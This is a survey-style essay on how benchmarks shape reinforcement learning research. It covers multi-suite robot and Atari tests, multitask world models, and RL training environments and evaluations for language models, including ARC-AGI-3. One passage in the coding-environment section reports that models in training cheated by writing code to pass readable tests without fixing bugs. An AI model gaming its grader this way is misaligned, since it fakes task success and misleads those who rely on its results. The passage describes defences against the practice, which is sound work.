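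In *Is it Enough to Optimize CNN Architectures on ImageNet?* (2021), Tuggener, Schmidhuber and Stadelmann tested only the network designs. They sampled 500 convolutional networks of varying depth and width and trained each on ImageNet and eight other datasets. The networks' performance rankings depended heavily on the dataset, and on some datasets the networks that did better on ImageNet tended to do worse. The rankings were much more similar when the researchers used a subset of ImageNet with fewer categories.

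RL researchers usually train each agent from scratch, so the fairer comparison is with vision networks trained from random starting weights. There, ImageNet also influenced network design, and the difficulty of the test (here, the number of categories) partly determined which networks looked good. Salaudeen and Hardt's retraining experiment points the other way, but their new dataset was as large as ImageNet and had as many categories. Vision still had an advantage because ImageNet was hard enough to make larger networks useful, and because anyone could download the winning network's weights without considering whether its design suited a small dataset.

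### An experiment to separate the explanations

The benchmark explanation predicts that a large network without stabilising parts should tie with a small one on easy tasks and beat it on hard ones, while the instability explanation predicts that it should often lose on both. With normalisation and residual connections in place, both explanations predict a tie on easy tasks and a win for the large network on hard ones, so those results can't show which explanation is right.

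A clean test would take a few simulated robots and make each one's task harder in small steps, for example by raising the speed it has to reach, while keeping the robot, observations and reward rule the same. Researchers would train critics of five sizes at each step, with and without the stabilising parts. With four robots, four levels of difficulty and 30 seeds, that comes to 4,800 runs, about a third as many as the BRO project used. Existing results suggest that instability explains the drop in scores better than a lack of room for improvement does. When Bjorck's group gave plain MLPs four hidden layers instead of two, scores rose on some tasks and fell on many others. SAC also did worse with larger MLPs on the humanoid tasks, where the small ones leave plenty of room for improvement.

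Testing whether the choice of tasks delayed the adoption of better network designs would take a different experiment. A team could collect a few dozen changes published by 2018, half to networks (such as residual connections and layer normalisation) and half to RL algorithms, and give each the same tuning budget. The team would then rank the changes, alone and in pairs, once on the five Gym robots and once on the humanoid and dog tasks. Testing pairs is essential because residual connections alone added only 50 points on the humanoid and dog tasks. If the same network changes ranked near the top of both lists, Gym results would have been enough to show their value, and researchers overlooked them for other reasons. If the network changes led only on the harder robots, a field that relied on Gym would have had good reason to discard them.

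## One algorithm tested on many suites, 2023 to 2026

The papers that introduced TD3 and SAC each relied on a single suite. Since 2023, some researchers have used a harder test, running one algorithm with fixed hyperparameters on several suites. This test doesn't require the field to agree on one benchmark, and tuning to a single robot no longer helps, because a setting that suits only Hopper will lose points on Atari.

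Most of the difficulty in using one algorithm on many suites comes from differences in scale. A step in the Control Suite gives a reward of at most 1, while one event in an Atari game can give hundreds. Observations range from a few numbers to a screen of pixels. A learning rate that works on one suite can fail on another.

### DreamerV3

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presented DreamerV3, and the work appeared in *Nature* in 2025. The algorithm learns a world model, a network that predicts what the environment will do next. An encoder compresses each observation into a short code, and a recurrent network combines the code with what came before. The model uses the result to predict the next code, the reward, whether the episode continues, and the observation itself. The policy trains on 16-step sequences generated by this model, while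 a critic estimates the rewards that would follow. In the real environment, the agent samples its actions from the policy without planning ahead.

Observations made of numbers, such as joint velocities, first go through a function called symlog:

$$\mathrm{symlog}(x)=\mathrm{sign}(x)\,\ln(|x|+1)$$

A reading of 0.1 becomes 0.095 and hardly changes, while 1,000 becomes 6.9, so one large reading can't swamp the rest.

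DreamerV3 predicts rewards and returns by classification. The network assigns probabilities to a set of fixed values, called bins, and its prediction is the average of the bins weighted by those probabilities. The bins run from about −485 million to 485 million, with wider gaps further from zero. If two neighbouring bins stood at 100 and 200, the training target for a return of 130 would be 70% on the first and 30% on the second. Training compares only probabilities, so a return of 10,000 doesn't cause larger weight updates than a return of 10. The agent can still tell a large reward from a small one, unlike DQN, which clips rewards.

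The policy also earns a small bonus for varied actions, which would count for nothing next to returns in the thousands. DreamerV3 therefore divides the returns by

$$\max(1,\,S)$$

where *S* is the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of recent returns. The 1 matters when rewards are rare. Nearly all returns are then close to zero, and dividing by a tiny *S* would magnify noise.

The images differ as much as the rewards. A 3D scene contains a lot of detail that doesn't matter for control, so the world model should simplify it heavily, but in a game with a static background a few pixels may be crucial. Earlier world models needed a different weight on one loss term for each kind of image. DreamerV3 gives that term a small weight and switches it off once the model can predict its codes for the images to within a fixed margin. This works for both kinds.

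Hafner and colleagues ran DreamerV3 on more than 150 tasks in eight domains with the same settings, and it outperformed methods designed and tuned for the individual benchmarks. In Minecraft it was the first algorithm to collect diamonds from scratch, without human data or a hand-made sequence of easier tasks. Earlier algorithms had got as far as an iron pickaxe. Specialized algorithms can still beat it on the benchmarks they were designed for, as one did on Craftax-Classic with a limit of one million steps.

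### TD-MPC2 and MR.Q

TD-MPC2 (2024) also learns a world model, but its model never reconstructs the observation. It predicts only the next code, the reward and the value, so it can ignore whatever doesn't affect the return. To act, the agent tries out short sequences of actions in the model and scores each by

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\,\hat r_t+\gamma^H\,\hat q_H$$

the predicted rewards over *H* steps plus the estimated value of where the sequence ends. Like DreamerV3, it treats rewards and values as classification on a logarithmic scale. Its original tests covered 104 tasks from four suites of simulated robots. The single setting includes a rule for choosing the discount factor, which means that the number itself can differ between tasks.

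MR.Q (2025), by Scott Fujimoto and others, drops the planning. *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes it as TD3 with extra prediction tasks. An encoder turns any form of observation into a fixed-length vector. Small models then predict the next vector, the reward and the end of the episode. Their errors train the encoder, but the agent never uses the predictions to choose an action. Since the actor and critic receive only the vector, they can stay the same from suite to suite. MR.Q also divides its value targets by the average size of the rewards seen so far.

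Its original tests covered 118 tasks: the five Gym robots, 28 Control Suite tasks run once from joint angles and once from camera images, and 57 Atari games. It did best on the Control Suite, but TD7 beat it on the Gym robots and DreamerV3 beat it on Atari, so none of these methods led on every suite.

Obando-Ceron and colleagues tested whether the extra predictions help by adding them to PPO on HalfCheetah and Humanoid, with networks of four sizes. Ordinary PPO gained little or nothing from a larger network, and on HalfCheetah the larger ones sometimes did worse. With the predictions added, PPO did better at every size. This fits the evidence that large value networks fail because of how they train, and it suggests that a steadier training signal than reward alone is part of the remedy.

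### One network for many tasks

All these tests still use a separate network for each task. Training one network on many tasks is harder because the tasks interfere with each other. With the usual squared error, a task with returns ten times larger also produces errors about ten times larger, so the network mostly learns that task.

BRC (Bigger, Regularized, Categorical), from Nauman and colleagues, combines three remedies. First, it divides each task's rewards by the highest return the agent has achieved on that task so far and trains the value network by classification. Second, it gives each task a learned embedding, a list of numbers that identifies the task to the network. Third, it uses a very large, stabilised value network. The group tested every combination of the three and attributed about 60% of the improvement to the large network.

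BRC was tested on 283 tasks from five benchmarks, with separate networks trained on groups of tasks, such as 50 robot-arm tasks, 20 tasks for a humanoid with hands, or 26 Atari games. The SAC version used settings that earlier work had tuned on single Control Suite tasks, with a larger batch. On the 20 humanoid tasks, the shared network needed half as much experience as the best single-task agents and one-fortieth as many weight updates. Single-task agents stopped improving once their networks reached about 64 million weights, while shared networks kept improving beyond 250 million.

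A shared network can also be useful to other people, unlike an agent trained on one Procgen game. Nauman and colleagues trained a simulated hand to manipulate 85 objects and then froze the network. For each of 29 new objects, they only chose the best existing embedding, which took 300 steps of experience. The hand succeeded with the new objects more than 90% of the time. This was a mild test of reuse, since the hand and the task stayed the same.

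Specialists keep some advantages here too. When trained on a fixed set of recordings from a mix of 80 tasks, BRC scored slightly lower than TD-MPC2. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) compares one network trained on 26 Atari games with 26 networks trained on one game each. The shared network had a higher mean score but a lower median, so its gains were concentrated in some of the games.

### The 200-task benchmark

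*Learning Massively Multitask World Models for Continuous Control* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2025) introduced MMBench, the most ambitious attempt at a common test for such networks. MMBench combines 200 training tasks from ten sources.

| Source | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Meta-World | 49 |
| ManiSkill3 | 36 |
| Atari | 27 |
| Control Suite | 21 |
| MiniArcade (new) | 19 |
| Control Suite, extended | 16 |
| OGBench (navigation) | 12 |
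| Box2D | 8 |
| MuJoCo | 6 |
| RoboDesk | 6 |

Every task comes with a written instruction, such as "Run forward as fast as possible", and 10 to 40 demonstrations. Each observation is a list of 128 numbers and each action a list of 16, with a mask marking the entries a given robot doesn't use. Another 20 tasks are for testing transfer.

Fitting the tasks into one format changed them. Hansen and colleagues switched off early termination in the MuJoCo tasks, as Voelcker's group had in one of its Hopper experiments. In the Atari games, the agent reads the console's 128 bytes of memory instead of the screen, uses continuous joystick actions, and plays for at most 1,000 steps. Scores on these versions can't be compared with earlier published results, so keeping the old names may mislead readers.

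Their agent, Newt, extends TD-MPC2. It first learns from the demonstrations and then practises on all 200 tasks for 100 million steps, or 500,000 per task. It scored higher than PPO and a fast version of TD3, with an average of 0.438 on a scale from 0 to 1. On many tasks, 1 is only an upper bound and may be unreachable. In the MuJoCo, Box2D and Atari groups, however, Newt often did no better than a network that only imitated the demonstrations. Hansen and colleagues suspect that these tasks have too little in common for practice on one to help with another.

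Newt did better at transfer. After 100,000 steps of further training on each of the 20 held-out tasks, it averaged 0.868, against 0.480 for an agent that started from scratch. But it had only a shallow understanding of the instructions. When told to push an unfamiliar object, it succeeded in 0.3% of trials. When the instruction called the object a cube, a word from its training, it succeeded in 21%. For picking objects up, the same substitution lowered success from 10.5% to zero.

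One full run takes 11.2 days on a single RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card, which is a modest amount of compute for 200 tasks. The team also released the environments, the demonstrations and more than 200 trained networks.

Obando-Ceron and colleagues, including Fujimoto, then ran MR.Q on MMBench. They were the first outside team to compare a rival method on the benchmark, and they changed both its training budget and its transfer set. They cut the main budget from 100 million steps to 10 million, arguing that long runs hide differences in how efficiently methods learn, and held out 28 tasks for the transfer test where Hansen and colleagues had held out 20. On all 200 tasks, MR.Q led Newt during training, for example by 0.11 to 0.08 after 2 million steps, but the two finished about level. Plain TD3 without the encoder matched or beat Newt in all four groups of tasks where they tried it,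 although Newt had clearly beaten its TD3 rival in the original paper. The shorter budget, the different implementation and the tuning could each explain this change.

### FlashSAC and the lists of 2026

In April 2026 a team including Hojoon Lee, first author of the SimBa papers, released FlashSAC. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) report testing it on over 60 tasks in ten simulators, though their task lists name eight suites. Compared with SAC, FlashSAC uses a larger network, much more parallel experience and far fewer weight updates. It also keeps weights, signals and gradients within fixed limits.

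On 15 robot tasks with short observations, such as gripping objects or walking on four legs, the algorithm roughly matched or slightly beat PPO. On ten harder tasks, with humanoids and many-fingered hands, it beat PPO by a wide margin, even though PPO had four times as many steps. It also beat TD-MPC2, MR.Q and SimBa-v2 on 40 further tasks in slower simulators.

The FlashSAC configuration that Kim and colleagues describe as single has three versions. With 1,024 simulated robots running in parallel, FlashSAC makes two weight updates per 1,024 steps. With one robot, it makes one update per step, or 512 times as many per step. It uses a third set of values for camera images. The discount factor also follows each simulator's default. "One setting" is therefore a looser claim here than for DreamerV3, though the adjustments are reasonable for different computing conditions, and the rival methods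 on the fast simulators had settings tuned for each task.

The FlashSAC paper also reports training a controller in simulation for a real Unitree G1 humanoid. FlashSAC learned to climb stairs in about four hours of training, while PPO took nearly 20. The main text describes the reward coefficients as identical for both, but the appendix lists different weights, including a penalty of 200 for falling that only PPO received. The reward is part of the task, so the two algorithms learned slightly different tasks, and the time saved doesn't come purely from the algorithm.

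Authors have not settled on one list of suites. The table covers the algorithms above, with MMBench in place of Newt.

| Suite | DreamerV3 | TD-MPC2 | MR.Q | BRC | MMBench | FlashSAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control Suite | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Atari | yes | no | yes | yes | altered | no |
| Meta-World | no | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Gym robots | no | no | yes | no | altered | yes |
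| ManiSkill | no | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| HumanoidBench | no | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| MyoSuite | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Procgen | yes | no | no | no | no | no |

Only the Control Suite appears in every column, and the tasks chosen from it vary. FlashSAC's joint-angle tests use ten Control Suite tasks, seven of them with the humanoid or the dog, while MMBench uses 21, mostly with simpler bodies.

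Other recent papers show the same partial overlap in tasks. *R2-Dreamer* (2026) uses 20 Control Suite tasks and 50 from Meta-World, and *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) pairs the 50 Meta-World tasks with 26 Atari games. *Multitask Adaptation of World Model with Capabilities Retention* (2026) adapts TD-MPC2 networks, trained on 70 tasks from the Control Suite and Meta-World, to ten new tasks. *Mastering Massive Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Mixture-of-Expert Decision Transformer* (2025) combines 160 tasks from three suites but explicitly does not propose them as a benchmark. At least one paper builds on MMBench. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) uses it to create a dataset of recordings from 210 tasks for training models that predict images.

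### How close this comes to ImageNet

Measured against ImageNet's first property, a common test, the practice falls short. Each team runs a different collection, often with its own training budget.

It is harder to judge whether the rankings are stable, because nobody has repeated these comparisons on a fresh set of suites. Larger collections should help, since the winner in JumpStart changed less often as the subsets grew. But rankings still depend heavily on the mix of tasks. MMBench averages over tasks, so Meta-World's 49 tasks count about eight times as much as MuJoCo's six. A method that gains 0.1 on every Meta-World task could lose 0.8 on every MuJoCo task and still come out ahead.

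Testing one algorithm on many suites does best on the third property, whether winning designs work elsewhere. Training the critic by classification goes back to C51, an Atari method, and is now part of DreamerV3, TD-MPC2, BRC, SimBa-v2 and FlashSAC. It spread much as batch normalisation did in vision. Testing on many suites probably helped, since someone who works on one robot can rescale its rewards by hand and has little need for a method that handles any scale.

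Letting researchers choose their suites brings back part of the old problem. A team can favour the kind of task on which its method is strong, as Kim and colleagues did openly by concentrating on complicated robots. Sometimes the choice follows a disappointing result. *Multi-Action Tangled Program Graphs for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Control* (Vacher, Beuve and colleagues, 2026) studies a method that evolves small programs instead of training a network. The method had not beaten a simpler version of itself on the standard MuJoCo tasks. The team argued, sensibly and plainly, that those tasks never call for several skills at once. They built a HalfCheetah course with five kinds of obstacle, and their method won there. But they designed the course to need what the method offers, so the win is weak evidence of how it would do on other problems.

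Fixing the hyperparameters prevents researchers from tuning a method to each suite separately, but they usually see the scores on every suite before choosing the values, so they can still tune it to the collection as a whole. BRC's borrowed values are better evidence of generality, because they came from the Control Suite and then worked for robot arms and simulated hands. A stricter test would freeze an algorithm and let another team pick the suite, much as the 2008 RL Competition tested entrants on conditions they hadn't seen.

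## Training environments for language models, 2025 and 2026

Nearly every agent described so far started with random weights and learned everything by acting. Much RL research now starts from a language model already trained on an enormous amount of text, and uses RL to make it better at particular kinds of work, such as solving maths problems or fixing software.

For language models, an environment usually means a prompt, a set of tools and a checker that scores the result. A maths problem may need no tools, and the checker compares the final answer with the correct one. In a programming problem, the tools let the model run commands and edit files. Someone who trains simulated robots would call this package a task, because it includes the reward.

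A language model acts by producing text, and it often gets a single reward after thousands of words. An untrained network would write gibberish and never get a reward, but a pretrained model solves some problems on its first attempts, so RL has successful attempts to reinforce.

A common algorithm for this is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model answers the same prompt several times, and the checker gives answer *i* the reward *r_i*. GRPO then compares each answer with its group:

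$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma}$$

Here r̄ is the average reward in the group and σ is the standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive *A* more likely and those with a negative *A* less likely. If two of five answers are correct, the correct ones get about +1.2 and the wrong ones about −0.8. If all five are right or all five are wrong, every value is zero and the model learns nothing. A task is therefore useful only for training a model that solves it some of the time.

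### One coding task, from prompt to reward

Suppose a Python library crashes when a user enters 29 February as a date. Somebody reports the bug, and a volunteer fixes it and adds tests for the fix. *Scaling Agentic RL*, published in July 2026 by Prime Intellect, a company that builds tools for training open models, describes how to turn such a fix into a training environment.

1. A program starts a sandbox, an isolated computer system, and loads the library as it was before the fix.
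2. The model receives the bug report as its prompt. The harness, which is the software connecting a model to its tools, passes the model's commands to the sandbox and returns the output. The model might search the code, reproduce the crash, edit a file and run some tests of its own.
3. When the model stops, the program saves its changes.
4. The program copies the volunteer's tests into the sandbox and runs them. The reward is 1 if they pass and 0 if they don't.

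The volunteer's tests are added to the sandbox only at the last step, because a model that can read them can write code that passes without fixing the bug. In some datasets, the tests were left readable. Prime Intellect has seen models cheat in its own training runs, and it doesn't think hiding the tests is enough to prevent this, since grading still happens on the machine the model has been using. It plans to move grading to a separate machine.

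The opposite error, rejecting a correct fix, is harder to catch. The volunteer's tests may check the exact wording of an error message or the name of an internal function, so a model that fixes the crash equally well in another way gets 0. Prime Intellect validates a task by checking that the tests pass with the volunteer's own fix and fail without any change. Neither check exposes an overly narrow test, because the volunteer wrote the tests to fit that fix.

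### Pooling the environments

Each group that built such environments used its own sandbox format and grading scripts, so environments from different groups were hard to combine. In August 2025, Prime Intellect described environments as fragmented and closed in *Environments Hub* (2025), and opened a site where anyone could publish them.

OpenEnv, launched by Meta's PyTorch team and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, standardises the connection instead. Its environments accept Gym's `reset` and `step` commands, plus `state`. They run as servers, so any training program can use them over a network. Hugging Face's *The Open Source Community is backing OpenEnv for Agentic RL* (June 2026) announced that a committee of nine organisations, including Nvidia and Prime Intellect, would coordinate the project. It describes OpenEnv as "a protocol layer, not a reward framework". OpenEnv leaves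 rewards and training methods to other software, much the same choice OpenAI made with Gym in 2016.

Prime Intellect's July 2026 release put 23 existing sets of tasks, about 365,000 tasks in all, behind one interface.

| Kind of work | Sets | Tasks | What usually decides the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 11 | about 198,000 | hidden tests |
| Using a command line | 4 | about 28,600 | hidden tests |
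| Searching the web | 8 | about 137,600 | a language model compares the answer with a known one |

SWE-smith, the largest set, supplies over 83,000 of the software tasks. It inserts bugs into working programs and keeps the tests that catch them, which is much faster than collecting real bug reports.

Many of the original tasks were broken. Of the 4,703 training tasks in Multi-SWE, 2,232 passed Prime Intellect's checks, which found that some tasks gave full marks for changing nothing. In SWE-rebench-V2, 6,275 of 32,079 passed, partly because the sandboxes for entire programming languages didn't work. The headline total of 365,000 still counts all 32,079, and some sets had not yet been checked, so the number of dependable tasks is well below that.

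### Why a large pool is not a benchmark

The pool has no fixed test because users decide which sets to train on and which to hold back. Well-known tests, such as SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports that people screened for fairness, appear alongside the training sets in the same format. The environment can also differ between users, since most of the search sets contain only questions and a scoring rule, and each team supplies its own search engine. BrowseComp-Plus is an exception. It includes a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents and its own search tool, so that different teams' results are comparable.

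The starting model is not fixed either. ImageNet entrants mostly trained their networks from scratch, so a better score could be credited to the design and the training. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran the same RL training on two versions of Qwen2.5, an open language model, with 3 and 7 billion weights. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the small model went from 62.2% to 64.6% and the large one from 68.8% to 74.0%. The two models were 6.6 points apart before any RL, which is more than RL added to either. A team with a mediocre training method could therefore beat a team with a good one by starting from a better model. GRPO makes methods even harder to compare, since a prompt that one model learns a lot from may be too hard or too easy for another to learn anything from.

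Researchers also have not agreed on an amount of compute. Prime Intellect's example run trains one model on one of the software sets for two days on six nodes of H200 chips. Chen and colleagues ran all their experiments on one server with four older chips. Atari researchers at least had a convention of training for 200 million frames.

### Do the usual tests reveal failures?

Language models do have fixed tests in some subjects, with separate training problems. Chen and colleagues asked whether these tests still show how well an RL-trained model generalises. They trained one copy of a model on the training problems and another, the "oracle", directly on the test problems, then gave both the test. They call the difference the oracle performance gap:

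$$\text{gap}=\frac{\text{oracle's accuracy}-\text{normally trained model's accuracy}}{\text{oracle's accuracy}}$$

A student who has practised on the actual exam questions should do much better than one who hasn't. The table shows the gap for the 7-billion-weight model, trained either with GRPO or by supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate written solutions.

| Test | RL, training problems | RL, test problems | Gap with RL | Gap with supervised fine-tuning |
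|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 74.0% | 74.0% | about 0 | 34.6% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 91.7% | 91.9% | 0.2% | 4.7% |
| DeepScaler (harder maths) | 42.4% | 42.6% | 0.7% | 36.0% |
| HeadQA (medical exams) | 75.2% | 75.6% | 0.5% | 32.0% |

Across both model sizes, the RL gap ranged from −0.8% to 1.1%. It stayed small with another RL algorithm, with a Llama model and on three further question sets. Chen and colleagues conclude that a test no longer measures generalisation just because it is unseen.

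The contrast with supervised fine-tuning is less telling than it looks, because that training damaged the models. The larger one scored 68.8% on MATH before any training and 64.2% after supervised fine-tuning on the test problems themselves. (On HeadQA, the supervised oracles' scores are identical to those of the untrained models, probably because someone copied figures into the wrong table.)

Another explanation for the near-zero gap is that rewarding right answers only makes the model more likely to produce solutions it already finds some of the time, and doesn't show it new ones. That would explain why training on a tenth of the MATH training problems raised the larger model to 73.6%, almost as high as training on all of them. If RL mostly brings out abilities the model gained in pretraining, the choice of problems matters little, and the gap reflects the training method as much as the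 test.

Three further experiments looked for weaknesses that the ordinary scores might hide.

Chen and colleagues trained separate models on each of five difficulty levels. On new problems from the hardest level, the small model scored 22.5% without training, 32.5% after training on the easiest problems and 47.5% after training on the hardest. The larger model's scores, in the same order, were 50.0%, 50.0% and 52.5%, a difference of about one problem. The team used scores on these same test problems to choose which saved version of each model to report, which makes all the trained models look a little better than they are.

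In another experiment, they trained models on 2,000 closely related problems and tested them on five groups of 80 problems that were less and less similar to the training problems. RL raised the larger model's score by 7.25 points on the most similar group but lowered it by 2.5 points, or about two problems, on the least similar. The shrinking benefit is believable, but the evidence that RL made the model worse on unfamiliar problems is thin.

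The largest drop came from changing the rules of mathematics. Another language model rewrote problems to include a false rule, for example that the number of divisors of 12 = 2² × 3 is the sum (2+1) + (1+1) = 5 instead of the product, 6. The larger model's accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% and the smaller one's from 64.2% to 36.0%, as the models often ignored the new rule and used the standard one. The comparison includes only RL-trained models, so it can't show whether RL or pretraining caused this habit. But it shows that a model can score about 75% on MATH and still have a serious weakness.

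### Hidden games: ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests agents on games that come without instructions. The foundation keeps some of the games hidden to prevent memorisation. As Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, the agent receives a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and a list of permitted actions, but not the rules or the goal. The score compares the number of actions the agent needs on each level with the number that people needed on their first try. To get 100%, an agent must finish every level of every game at least as efficiently as the human baseline. The Decoder reported at launch that people had solved all 135 games without instructions.

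| 2026 | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.51% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 100% |
| December | Tufa Labs, winner of the limited-compute competition | 72.56% |

The September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the last two from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The Standard harness lets a model keep notes of its choosing. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations. Changing the harness alone raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 62.7% to nearly 100%. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for GPT-5.6. As with wrappers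 in Gym, two teams can name the same model and the same games but run different tests because their harnesses differ.

ARC-AGI-3 meets the first part of the ImageNet yardstick better than the pools do, because everybody is tested on the same hidden games under a common scoring rule. Hiding the games matters because researchers can use their scores on public games to decide what to run next. Zeng and colleagues did this when they scored 99% on the public set, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% without their harness. They ran one model on every game, reran the games that scored below 80 with a stronger model, and kept the higher score.

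The test has already stopped separating the best models, though. The top score went from under 1% to 99.9% in just over five months, while ImageNet's contest ran for seven years. With the Provider Adapter, four reasoning settings of GPT-6 Astra scored between 98.4% and 99.9%, too close for their order to mean much. Under the Standard harness they ranged from 38.6% to 62.7%, and runs with more reasoning cost less because a model that reasons longer makes fewer moves. The Standard harness may still be useful for ranking. The competition, which gives every entry the same hardware and time, is also still useful for that.

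ARC-AGI-3 also ranks finished systems rather than training methods. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, running for nine hours on one graphics card. The agent learns the test games by trial and error without training any weights on them. It tries short sequences of actions and records confirmed rules and rejected guesses in text files that it reads later. RL did contribute to one selected entry, which switched to RL-trained weights after six hours. Frieder credits the result to many complementary choices rather than any single component, so researchers can't tell from the leaderboard whether one RL method beats another.

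Several strong systems arrived at a similar idea, which is to write down a game's rules. Zeng and colleagues make the model write the rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and plan inside it. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists two independent entries that work in much the same way, one of which scored 100% on the public games. According to ARC Prize, GPT-6 Astra developed its own shorthand for a game's rules without such a harness. DreamerV3's world model is instead a network that needs far more experience to train. Written world models may be the closest thing here to a design that spreads because it wins on a shared test, as residual connections did, though they change how people use a network rather than the network itself.

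### What these tasks steer

A language model's architecture is mostly settled before RL begins. A researcher working on Hopper can try a different network in an afternoon, but changing the architecture of a language model usually means repeating its pretraining. Frieder started from an open model with 176 billion weights and changed its architecture only to make it small enough for the available hardware. The choice of RL tasks therefore has little influence on the architecture of language models, but a good deal on rewards, data and training methods.

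Training environments steer development towards work that a program can check. It is easier to build an environment for fixing a bug that already has a test than for designing software that people will find pleasant to use. Over half of the tasks in Prime Intellect's pool are software repairs or similar jobs. Environments also steer development towards particular harnesses. Hugging Face attributes some of the improvement in commercial coding agents to training each model on the harness it will run in, but this makes the model's score harder to compare with others.

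The mix of training tasks also affects what the model can do afterwards. A March 2026 survey of RL environments by Luo and colleagues cites experiments in which training on maths alone improved a model's results on logic puzzles by 13.35% and lowered its programming results by 3.23%. Training on maths and puzzles together lowered programming results by 22.56%, and adding programming tasks to the mix prevented that drop. The survey also cites evidence that RL transfers best between maths, code and science, which are common in pretraining text, and hardly at all from abstract logic. This fits the idea that RL on these models mostly brings out knowledge they already have.

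Luo and colleagues also found that the field has split into two groups. Agents built on language models rely on knowledge from pretraining and mainly need to reason from what they read, while other agents learn a particular domain largely through planning and search. Even in the second group, robotics and continuous control fell from 30.4% of papers in 2015–2019 to 15.9% since 2020, and games fell from 12.6% to 3.0%. Optimising systems such as supply chains and power grids now accounts for 48.6%. A shared suite of games or simulated robots would therefore represent a shrinking share of RL research.

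The survey also argues that increasingly complex environments have driven progress in RL, alongside better methods. Counts of papers show only that environments and methods changed together, and the survey's own timeline suggests that new models often led to new environments. Its dividing lines include the releases of two models, GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4 in 2023. People could only use bug reports and web pages as environments once they had models that could read them. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that publication bias towards language models may have skewed their findings, and that the move into industry may reflect short-term trends. A direct test would be to train copies of one model with the same method and compute, some on simpler environments and some on more complex ones, and compare them on tasks from neither set.
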